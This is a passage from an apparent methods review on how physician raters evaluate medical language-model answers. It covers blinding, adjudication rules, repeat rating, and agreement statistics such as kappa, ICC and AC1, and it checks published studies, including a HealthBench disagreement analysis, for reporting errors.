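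Physicians don't necessarily share this distrust. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, researchers gave physicians X-rays with correct diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. The physicians rated the AI-labelled advice as higher quality. Doctors have had AI tools for reading X-rays for years, so this result may not carry over to treatment plans or letters to patients.

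An experiment with only correct advice can't show whether a label naming the source makes physicians overlook mistakes. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* varied both the stated source and the correctness of advice on chest X-rays. For a rating study, varying correctness is more important than varying the source, because the worst effect of a trusted name would be to make raters approve a dangerous answer.

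According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a randomised study found that internal medicine faculty rated written consultation advice generated by AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, regardless of the perceived source. Measuring adoption as well as ratings is useful because a doctor can rate advice highly without following it.

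Studies of internists still need blinding despite this result. An average effect near zero can arise when the biases of enthusiasts and sceptics cancel out. The two groups might balance in a large study, but a panel of two could easily consist of two sceptics. Hiding the source also takes much less work than finding out what each rater thinks of AI and adjusting for it.

### The Ben-Gurion study

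Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had the same physicians rate answers first knowing their source and then blinded to it. The researchers, most of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, recruited five physicians, each from a different field, including internal medicine and general paediatrics. The physicians brought questions about their own patients that they couldn't answer without consulting the medical literature.

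In the unblinded stage, each physician asked GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence five of these questions. They could ask each model up to ten questions per case before rating its final answer on eight statements, such as whether it was reliable and clearly presented. In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new questions. Trained researchers asked the same three models these questions and prepared one more answer to each by searching the literature without AI. The physicians then received all four answers in a similar layout, length and style.

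The 75 unblinded and 75 blinded ratings of the models' answers had the same median, 4.0 out of 5 (p = 0.90). Blinding appears to have made no difference, but the comparison can't show this, because much else changed between the stages. The questions were new, and somebody else typed them. The researchers had also standardised the answers, whereas in the unblinded stage the physicians saw the models' raw output. (A figure caption describes the questions as the same in both stages, but the methods and the list of limitations both say they were different.)

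These changes could have hidden a real effect of blinding. A physician who can steer the conversation through ten questions should end up with a more useful answer, which would raise the unblinded scores. Distrust of AI might have lowered them by a similar amount. The study was also small. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that, if scores had a standard deviation of 1, their 25 matched comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more, which is large on a five-point scale. With five raters, one enthusiast or sceptic also has a large influence on the results.

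In the blinded stage, physicians scored the human researchers' answers significantly higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010). However, the study tested eight statements without correcting for multiple tests, and none of the three results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Overall satisfaction didn't differ significantly (p = 0.10). The physicians also knew that a human had written one answer in four, so they may have tried to guess which one, and the paper reports no check on whether they guessed correctly.

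The most worrying result concerns the references in the answers. About 65% of GPT-o1's citations referred to works that didn't exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were about equally satisfied with both. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. That explanation doesn't fit the blinded stage well, because the physicians didn't know which answers came from a machine. More likely, they didn't look up the references, a problem that blinding doesn't fix even though it removes one source of bias.

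A cleaner experiment would fix the questions and answers in advance. Each physician could rate 60 answers, with the true author shown for a random half and hidden for the rest. For the next physician, the halves would be reversed. Every answer would then be rated both with and without its author shown.

### Practice and independent rating

Before the main study, raters usually score some practice cases and compare the results to find out where they understand the scale differently. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* (Habibi, Rajai Firouzabadi and colleagues, 2025) defined a "partially accurate" diagnosis as one that located the problem correctly but got the cause wrong, or that would lead to the right diagnosis after confirmatory tests. Without that definition, one doctor might mark a wrong cause as inaccurate while another gave it half credit. The distinction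 mattered because 13 of the model's 25 diagnoses fell into this category.

If a researcher tells the raters the correct score for each practice case, high agreement later may show only that they learned the researcher's opinion. It is better to let them disagree and then rewrite the unclear instruction. The practice cases should stay out of the final results, and the instructions shouldn't change once the main round begins, or raters will judge early and late answers by different standards.

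In the main round, the raters work alone. To measure agreement, the researchers need two verdicts on a good number of cases, but not all. Kocaman and colleagues used 100 of their 500 test cases for this, sampling them at random within groups to keep the full set's mix of tasks and specialties. If they had taken the first 100 cases the raters finished, they might have measured agreement mostly on short, easy ones.

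### Settling disagreements

When two raters disagree about an answer after the independent round, researchers often want a single verdict. Habibi and colleagues had the two doctors discuss each disagreement with a third assessor to reach a single assessment of every answer. The published kappa for accuracy, 0.93, corresponds to one disputed diagnosis out of 25, so adjudication lost very little information in that study.

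Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues had more disagreement. Their two physicians scored 360 answers out of 24 points, and their totals differed for 125 of them, mostly by one or two points. The researchers averaged the two scores for most of these. For the 18 answers (5%) with the largest gaps, which ranged from 3 to 8 points, they instead used the score of a third physician with over ten years' experience.

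Averaging small differences and sending only the large ones to an experienced third physician is a sensible use of that physician's time. But a rule based on the top 5% of differences sends about 18 answers to review however much the raters disagree. A careless pair of raters might differ by 6 points on a quarter of the answers, and the third physician would never see most of those. With a fixed threshold, such as any gap of 3 points or more, the number of answers reviewed would depend on how much the raters disagreed.

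Letting the third score replace the others also gives one person a lot of power. If the first two physicians gave an answer 20 and 12 and the third gave it 21, the final score would be 21, and the physician who saw serious faults would have no influence on it. The median would be 20, which is still far from that physician's score, but using the median prevents an adjudicator who is more extreme than both raters from setting the final score.

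Adjudication can't have produced the study's main finding, that some models did better in English. Each model gave 30 answers in each language. If the third physician's score fell between the first two, it could differ from their average by at most 4 points, which would move the model's average in that language by at most about 0.13 points. Even if all 18 changes had moved the same average in the same direction, the total shift would have been at most 2.4 points, and Qwen2.5 scored 6.73 points higher in English.

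Adjudicators need blinding at least as much as the first raters do. When two competent doctors disagree, the case is probably close, and an adjudicator's belief about who wrote an answer can change the decision. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) compared an AI system's suggestions for patients in virtual urgent care with the physicians' subsequent decisions. The American Council on Science and Health commentary *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* points out that the adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, and that nearly 60% of disagreements needed a third expert. An unblinded tiebreaker therefore had many chances to affect the result.

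Whatever the tiebreaking rule, a third rater who sees only disputed answers cannot catch mistakes that the first two both missed. If both overlook an invented blood result, for example, it stays in the final data. Researchers could also give the third rater a random sample of undisputed answers, without marking which are which. They could then estimate how many shared mistakes remain, and the third rater could not assume that every answer was disputed.

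### What a single label hides

A single label per answer lets researchers report that a model was accurate in, say, 80% of cases, and gives an automated grader something to match, but it doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Suppose a panel's final labels mark 90 of 100 answers safe for each of two models. The two raters agreed about every answer from the first model but split over 30 from the second, and the adjudicator judged 25 of those 30 safe. I would expect a hospital to worry more about the second model, but the final labels make the two look equal.

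Researchers should calculate agreement from the verdicts that raters gave before any discussion. Because the discussion continues until the raters agree on everything, agreement calculated afterwards would reflect the procedure instead of the answers. Even a partial discussion makes the measurement unreliable, since a persuasive rater can produce high agreement that a different pair of doctors wouldn't reach.

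Several of these studies properly measured agreement before resolving disagreements. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues calculated it before the third physician's review. *Superhuman performance* reports that the two raters of the NEJM cases initially agreed on 120 of 143 lists of diagnoses and settled the other 23 through discussion. Publishing the original verdicts next to the final labels would also let readers recalculate the results with each rater's scores alone. If the better model changes depending on the rater, the adjudicated ranking deserves little confidence.

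### Rating the same answers again

In a last round, raters can score some of the same answers again after a gap, without seeing their earlier scores, to check how consistently each rater scores. Kocaman and colleagues included such a gap, which they call a washout period, and say it was meant to test the stability of the models' performance over time. If the outputs are the same on both occasions, though, any change in the scores must come from the raters.

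Two raters scored answers from ChatGPT 5.4, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1, then repeated their ratings after one week. The table shows how often two sets of scores matched exactly. The percentages are all multiples of five and, together with the published kappas, are consistent with a sample of 20 answers.

| Criterion | Between raters, first round | Between raters, a week later | Rater 1 with own earlier score | Rater 2 with own earlier score |
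|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 85% | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Appropriate management | 80% | 50% | 85% | 65% |
| Safety | 90% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Completeness | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Clarity | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Fabrication (yes or no) | 95% | 80% | 90% | 85% |

Exact agreement between the raters on diagnostic accuracy fell from 17 of 20 answers (85%) to 12 (60%). A drop of five answers could be chance, but agreement also fell on four of the other five criteria. The kappa for diagnostic accuracy fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, because the researchers used a version that gives little weight to small differences. Both values count as "almost perfect" by a common convention.

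A rater's consistency limits how well anyone else can agree with them. If the raters' changes of mind are random and independent, the long-run agreement between two raters can't exceed the square root of the product of their self-agreement rates. For diagnostic accuracy, the limit is √(0.85 × 0.80), or about 82%. First-round agreement was above its limit on every criterion except clarity. With 20 answers, this may be luck, or the raters may have begun with a shared understanding of the scale, perhaps from recent practice, that had faded a week later.

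The fabrication flags are more troubling than the scores. If fabrications were the minority, the published figures imply that one rater flagged four answers in the first round and the other flagged the same four plus one more. A week later, each rater flagged four answers, with only two in common. Whether an answer contains an invented fact shouldn't change in a week, so at least one rater must have missed fabrications or raised false alarms. A study that stopped after the first round would have reported near-perfect detection.

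Raters who score the same answers again after a week may remember striking ones and repeat their earlier scores, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If they wait a year, they may have good reason to change their minds because of a new guideline. A gap of a month or two, with the answers in a new random order, would largely avoid both problems. Raters don't need to repeat the whole study, but 20 answers are too few to distinguish a real decline from chance.

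## Measuring agreement between raters

In the study where raters rescored the same answers after a week, exact agreement on diagnostic accuracy fell much further than kappa. Both statistics were correct, but they treat near misses differently. Researchers also use several other agreement statistics, which can differ just as much on the same ratings.

### Kappa and its relatives

Percent agreement, written $P_o$, is the share of outputs to which both raters gave the same verdict. It is easy to understand but flatters raters who approve nearly everything, because they will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

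$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_e$ is the rate of agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each verdict and adding up the results. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two doctors check 100 answers for safety. One calls 15 unsafe and the other calls 10 unsafe, but only 5 answers are on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on the 80 that neither flagged, so observed agreement ($P_o$) is 85%. Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90, or 78%. Kappa is therefore 0.07/0.22, or 0.32, which describes their agreement more fairly than 85% does because they mostly flagged different answers.

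Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps larger penalties:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that the first rater scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights set the penalty to the absolute difference between the two scores. Quadratic weights square that difference, so a one-point difference gets a penalty of 1 and a four-point difference gets 16. Kappa can therefore stay high while exact agreement drops, as long as the new disagreements are small.

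Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters who sort outputs into unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and any type of scale, even when some ratings are missing. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one verdict is much more common than the rest. Kendall's W is for raters who rank outputs, such as the 23 experts who ranked five models' answers about hypospadias surgery. It runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

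In *ClinAlign*, three physicians made the same choice 55.2% of the time. When they split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so average agreement between pairs was about 70%. If the physicians chose each side equally often, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.40.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

For numerical scores, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). The most common version treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the output, the rater's general strictness and a remainder. The remainder includes both inconsistency and real differences of opinion about a particular output. The reliability of one rater's score is

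$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{output}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, a measure of spread. The "2" stands for a model in which all raters score all outputs and represent a larger population of possible raters. The "1" means a single rater. For the average of $k$ raters, the formula becomes

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{output}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{remainder}})/k}$$

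Both formulas measure absolute agreement. Another version, the consistency ICC, leaves out the rater variance. If one doctor always scores a point lower than another, their consistency ICC is 1, but their absolute-agreement ICC is lower. This constant gap doesn't bias comparisons between models if both doctors score every model, but it does if each scores a different model. It also matters if a hospital accepts only answers that score at least 4. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both versions, because a higher consistency value shows that some raters are systematically stricter than others.

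The variance components can be more informative than the ICC. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* reports single-rater ICCs from 0.01 to 0.34 for three evaluators, depending on the system and the quality being judged. Differences between raters accounted for 15% to 45% of the variance, and differences between clinical scenarios for 0.1% to 35%. In the worst case, a score carried almost no information about the answer. When raters account for a large share of the variance, clearer instructions or more training might help, but they would do less to reduce the remaining variance, which was 40% to 60% of the total.

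### Two kappas near zero

In the hospital study, Nagar and colleagues calculated agreement on the preference pairs that both members of a cohort had judged. The two surgeons agreed on 78.2% of their pairs, with a kappa of 0.034. The two family-medicine clinicians agreed on 47.4%, with a kappa of 0.051. The surgeons' kappa was slightly lower even though they agreed on a larger share of pairs.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind each value:

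$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

It is about 77% for the surgeons and 45% for the family-medicine clinicians. The difference follows from the published counts. The table combines the comparisons with all three rival models and leaves out the few pairs with a tie.

| Cohort | Both chose CLR-voyance-8B | Both chose the rival | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 78 | 1 | 19 |
| Obesity | 105 | 31 | 156 |

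Both surgeons chose CLR-voyance-8B so often that they would have agreed on most pairs even if they had picked their exceptions at random. Nagar and colleagues correctly identify this as the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one verdict dominates. The low kappa is still informative, though. The surgeons chose a rival 21 times between them. If those choices had been unrelated, they would have coincided on about one pair at most, and they coincided on one. The surgeons clearly shared a preference for CLR-voyance-8B, but the data show no sign that they agreed on which cases were exceptions.

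The family-medicine clinicians' low kappa reflects real disagreement, because they made opposite choices in more than half of their pairs. Their chance agreement was 45%. With two options and hardly any ties, it can fall this far below 50% only if one rater usually prefers the model and the other usually prefers its rivals. The two clinicians therefore leaned in opposite directions overall, as they did in the GPT-5 comparisons.

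Gwet's AC1, calculated from the counts in the table, is about 0.76 for the surgeons and about 0 for the family-medicine clinicians. For two options, AC1's chance agreement is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of all verdicts that went to one option. This falls as the verdicts become more lopsided, whereas kappa's chance agreement rises.

AC1 has the opposite weakness, since two raters who tick "safe" for every answer without reading any would have an AC1 of 1. Kappa can't be calculated for them, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Nor can it be calculated for the two evaluators in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, who put all 120 answers in the same category for recognising the diagnosis. Because no answer failed, their agreement doesn't show whether they would have recognised a failure.

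The paradox is common when clinicians rate models, because most answers are acceptable and most flags are rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that it tends to appear when one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. It also affects Fleiss' kappa. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether a model's answer would have influenced their own decision. They all agreed in 91.7% of cases, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.028. The simplest remedy is to print the full table of verdicts. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) also suggests reporting two or more statistics, which should point in the same direction.

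The hospital study's raters agreed much more when they marked answers against a rubric than when they gave preferences. With the rubric, kappa was 0.749 for the surgeons, 0.658 for the family-medicine clinicians and 0.702 overall. The low kappas for preferences therefore don't mean that the raters were careless or poorly qualified. A rubric item is a narrow question, such as whether an answer mentions checking kidney function, while a preference also depends on what each rater values.

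The comparison between the two tasks isn't entirely fair. The analysis plan included only criteria the raters had kept as suitable, which removed some they might have disagreed about. The marks were also more evenly split than the surgeons' preferences, so chance agreement would have been lower.

### One rater or the average of five

For *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026), Kremer, Knitza and colleagues asked German patient organisations for the questions that matter most to people with lupus and three related diseases. Five rheumatologists judged the answers that three language models and Google's AI-written search summaries gave to the 80 questions. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.109 for a single rheumatologist and 0.379 for the average of all five.

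The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}_1} = \frac{5 \times 0.109}{1 + 4 \times 0.109} \approx 0.38$$

Averaging raises reliability because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency, while the quality of the answer affects all five scores. The reliabilities of 0.109 for a single rheumatologist and 0.379 for the average of five reflect the same level of agreement between the rheumatologists. About 11% of the variance in one rheumatologist's scores came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from differences between raters or residual variation. Averaging the scores of 25 such raters would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.75.

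A study can find a difference between models even when the ICC is low, because noisy judgements can add up to a clear preference over many questions. The rheumatologists ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first 63% of the time and Google's summaries last 57% of the time. However, one rheumatologist's score for a single answer deserves little weight.

Readers can't interpret "ICC = 0.80" without knowing which ICC was calculated. If the figure describes one rater, the raters agree well. If it describes the average of three raters, the single-rater value is 0.57, and if it describes the average of ten, it is 0.29. The choice between consistency and absolute agreement also changes the value. According to *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, researchers can choose from ten ICC calculations, but none of the reviewed studies that used an ICC stated which one.

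The right form of the ICC depends on how the researchers use the scores. If three doctors score every answer and the results use their average, the averaged ICC is appropriate. If three doctors score a sample to measure agreement and one doctor scores everything else, the single-rater ICC describes most of the data. A hospital that plans to have one doctor check each draft also needs the single-rater figure. Researchers can easily publish both, as Kremer and colleagues did.

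### Why published values differ so much

Across these studies, ICCs run from almost 0 to 0.98. Averaging explains part of the spread, but the raters' task, their training and the range of answers they see also matter.

Agreement tends to be highest on tasks with a concrete standard. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested six systems on 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer. Three reviewers with expertise in mouth and jaw surgery scored 900 answers, each shown with a reference answer from the guideline. The ICC for the reviewers' averaged scores was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.968 for comprehensiveness. For clarity, which a reviewer can't check against a guideline, it was 0.737. Converted to a single reviewer, these values become 0.89, 0.91 and 0.48.

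Kremer and colleagues' study has a similar contrast. In addition to the rheumatologists' ratings, it had two raters judge whether European guidelines answered each patient question fully, partly or not at all, with a weighted kappa of 0.867. Checking whether a document answers a question depends much less on personal taste than judging how empathetic a reply is.

Shared training also helps. Vollmer and colleagues' reviewers first scored ten practice answers together and discussed their differences, whereas the rheumatologists received no training. But training doesn't guarantee agreement on every item. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave three other rheumatologists, in Beijing, two hours of training, then had them score 140 consent texts on 13 items. A model had written half of the texts and physicians the other half. The averaged ICC ranged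 from 0.53 to 0.98 across the items, even though the raters, training and texts were the same for each.

The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality, even if the raters are equally precise. Suppose the rater and residual variances always add up to 0.2. If the variance in output quality is 0.05, the single-rater ICC is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. If it is 0.6, the ICC is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

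Something close to this happened in Zhao, Zhang and Liu's *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compared ChatGPT 5.5 with DeepSeek V3 on questions about health after childbirth. The same three experts, trained together, rated both stages. On 30 questions based on guidelines, the models' average correctness scores were 4.00 and 3.88 out of 5, and the experts' averaged ICC was 0.435. On questions from 120 real patients, the scores were 4.75 and 3.35, and the ICC was 0.895. The wider gap between the models would be enough to produce a large increase in the ICC, but it may not explain the whole increase, because the tasks also differed.

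The highest ICC in the Beijing study, 0.98, probably has the same explanation. If the items follow the order of the scoring scale, this ICC is for the item on alternative treatments, where the model's texts had a median score of 5 and the physicians' texts a median of 1. Raters could easily see that difference. Researchers could raise their ICC just by adding a very bad model to the comparison, so readers should look at the spread of scores before concluding that one panel is more reliable than another.

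In the table, "about" marks values calculated from the published average with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Study and judgement | ICC, one rater | ICC, panel average |
|---|---|---|
| *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, several qualities | 0.01–0.34 | 0.03–0.61 |
| Kremer and colleagues, answers to patients | 0.109 | 0.379 |
| Zhao and colleagues, correctness on guideline questions | about 0.20 | 0.435 |
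| Zhao and colleagues, correctness on real patients' questions | 0.741 | 0.895 |
| Xie and colleagues, lowest and highest of 13 items | about 0.27 and 0.94 | 0.53 and 0.98 |
| Vollmer and colleagues, accuracy | about 0.89 | 0.959 |

An ICC can be high even when it isn't based on the raters' average score. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases scored 180 answers on six qualities. Their single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, and their scores for the same answer on each quality never differed by more than one point. Their weighted kappas were nearly identical to their ICCs, as expected, because kappa with quadratic weights measures almost the same thing as a single-rater ICC for absolute agreement.

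### Labels for the numbers

Most papers translate kappa into words using the bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and didn't derive them from the harm that disagreement causes. A value that is good enough for one purpose can be inadequate for another.

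In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, for example, four clinicians rated replies that health workers had written with and without GPT's help. They agreed least on safety, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.50 and 0.44, which both count as "moderate". A clinic could accept moderate agreement about empathy, but might want more before relying on these raters to identify dangerous advice.

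The bands also make values look comparable when they aren't. Geijer and colleagues point out that kappa depends so heavily on how common each verdict is that it supports only broad comparisons between studies. They also don't think the bands suit AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied the bands to both statistics for one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder. The same diagnoses had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757).

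Papers label the same ICC values differently. Ye and colleagues would call an averaged ICC of 0.78 "excellent" because they start that band at 0.75, but Zhao and colleagues, who start it at 0.90, would call it only "good". Xie and colleagues call anything from 0.70 upwards good, citing the same guideline that Zhao and colleagues use to label 0.70 as moderate. Readers can ignore the label and look at the ICC itself, its confidence interval and which form of the ICC was used.

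### Spotting a faulty report

Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on 40 questions patients ask before breast reconstruction with abdominal tissue. Eight plastic surgeons judged the answers. The paper reports that Cohen's kappa for their agreement was −73.428 on which answer was most correct and easy to understand, −22.342 on which belonged in a patient brochure and −6.125 on which was least helpful or potentially problematic.

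Kappa can't be lower than −1, so these values are impossible. Even if two raters never agreed, a kappa of −73.428 would require chance agreement of about 98.7%. Chance agreement is that high only when both raters use the same single verdict for almost every case, and they would then have to agree on most cases.

The paper also doesn't explain how it applied Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, to eight. It gives the value for informativeness as −0.125 in the text and −0.128 in a table. The researchers may have mislabeled a different statistic, since Cronbach's alpha and some averaged ICCs have no lower limit. That is only a guess, and checking it would require the surgeons' original verdicts.

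Tabrisi and colleagues interpret the negative values as a sign that qualities such as relevance are subjective, and take the kappa of 0.963 for accuracy to show that experts judge correctness consistently. Both conclusions may be true, but these figures can't support either. The value of 0.963 looks plausible, but if it came from the same faulty calculation as the others, it is no more trustworthy.

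Some papers make smaller errors in reporting agreement. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* gives the range of kappa as 0 to 1, but kappa can also be negative. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* reports averaged ICCs from 0.775 to 0.904 but describes them all as above 0.85. Nagar and colleagues use the Landis-Koch bands to call a kappa of 0.42 between their automated grader and the clinicians "substantial", but a kappa of 0.42 is moderate on those bands.

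Readers can catch many such mistakes with a calculator. They can check that the statistic suits the number of raters, that the text matches the tables and that kappa lies between −1 and 1. If a paper gives both percent agreement and kappa, the implied chance agreement must lie between 0% and 100%. If it gives both the single-rater and average-rater ICC, the Spearman-Brown formula should convert one into the other. Kremer and colleagues' figures are consistent with this formula, apart from rounding.

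### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement statistics measure how closely raters match each other, not whether they are correct. If three doctors learned the same outdated advice, they will all mark a correct answer as wrong, and their ICC will be high. A reference answer can mislead a whole panel in the same way. Vollmer and colleagues took theirs from a guideline dated March 2021 but collected the models' answers in late 2025, so an answer based on newer evidence could have lost marks from all three reviewers without lowering their agreement.

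Their study also shows that a panel can agree closely within each round while its scores change between rounds. In a later round, the researchers removed citations from the answers and repeated the same kind of blinded scoring. The ICC was 0.965, as high as before, but the average accuracy score for the system with access to the guideline rose from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5. An ICC calculated within a single round could not have revealed this change.

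Vollmer and colleagues attribute the rise to the reviewers' expectations. When asked which answers had come from a system with guideline access, the reviewers were right 98.5% of the time, so the blinding had failed. If all three recognised those answers and expected them to be better, they would have raised their scores together, and such a shared bias can increase the ICC. The researchers therefore stopped using the human scores as their main evidence that guideline access helped, and relied first on the system's logs, which recorded whether it had retrieved the passages it cited.

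## Why physicians disagree and how large a study must be

Agreement statistics don't show whether disagreement comes from the raters, the criteria or the cases. If some physicians are stricter than others, a study needs more physicians, but if a criterion is vague, researchers should rewrite it. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians had given for HealthBench.

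### Physicians, criteria and cases

In these data, a case is one model answer judged against one criterion. Physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion in 29,511 cases, using 34 criteria, and disagreed on 22.5% of them. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician raters, so most disagreements have no majority.

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to split the variation in verdicts into differences in physicians' general leniency, differences between criteria and a remainder.

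| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' 2.4% share of the variance is small but not negligible. A variance of 0.0043 means a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so if the average physician passes 76% of answers, a fairly strict one passes 69% and a fairly lenient one 82%. A few unusual physicians don't explain the disagreement, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

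The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' decisions, but mostly because some criteria are so easy that every physician marks them "met". It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method.

### When physicians disagree

Disagreement peaks on middling answers. The researchers measured an answer's quality by its average pass rate. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases with a pass rate above 94%, and on 38.5% of those with a pass rate below half. The second group mixes middling answers with very bad ones, for which the fitted curve shows less disagreement. Some of this pattern is arithmetic. If every physician has the same probability $p$ of passing an answer, two of them will disagree $2p(1-p)$ of the time, which is 50% when $p$ is one half and about 10% when $p$ is 95%. To reduce this overlap between quality and disagreement,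 the researchers left each case's own verdicts out of its quality score. Quality then explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Physicians also disagree more when a message is ambiguous or incomplete. HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged some conversations by type of uncertainty. Raters disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 28.0% of cases where the message was ambiguous or left out something important, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. For example, if someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen but doesn't say whether they have kidney problems, one physician may want the model to ask first, while another may accept an answer that lists the usual warnings.

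Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medical knowledge was uncertain, almost the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. Presumably they could agree that a good answer should acknowledge the uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in missing information could reduce disagreement. It probably would, but the effect may be smaller than 2.55 suggests. As they describe it, the comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion physicians were judging, and the criteria depend partly on the type of conversation. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% on criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% on those about asking for context. The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so differences between criteria could account for much of that 3.4%. A direct test would add the missing facts to a random half of the messages and have physicians judge answers to both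 halves.

Matching physicians to cases in their own specialty made no detectable difference (p = 0.40). The researchers call this test underpowered because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, which usually covered a mixture of specialties. Wrong guesses would hide a real effect, so the result doesn't justify having physicians rate cases outside their specialty.

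Researchers also can't easily predict which cases will divide physicians. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a model based on features such as wording and length picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the full text did no better than guessing. A study therefore can't save much money by sending only the likely disputes to a second rater.

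### What the leftover may contain

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole unexplained 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgement, but some of it must come from real differences between answers. Their statistical model has no term for the case, so the difference between an excellent answer that both physicians pass and a very poor one that both fail also counts as unexplained.

The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much. With verdicts coded as 1 and 0, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11. Differences in how lenient physicians are overall account for 0.004 of this, and the rest is disagreement about particular cases. That disagreement makes up roughly three quarters of the 0.148. The remaining quarter, about 0.04, comes from differences between answers that physicians agree on.

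This disagreement has two possible sources. A physician may be consistently strict about chest pain, for example, and relaxed about rashes. Psychologists call this pattern noise, to distinguish it from level noise, which is a difference in general leniency. The physician might also give a different verdict on the same case on another day, which is called occasion noise.

No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the leftover variation is occasion noise, meaning a physician's inconsistency when judging the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20% to 40%, based on a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. Examining tissue under a microscope is very different from checking whether an answer meets a criterion, so the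 estimate is little more than a guess. Having each physician judge a few dozen cases twice would measure occasion noise directly.

### More physicians or more cases

Suppose researchers want to know how often a model's answers meet one criterion. They have $k$ physicians, who share $n$ ratings equally, and every rating is of a different case. The standard error of the pass rate is

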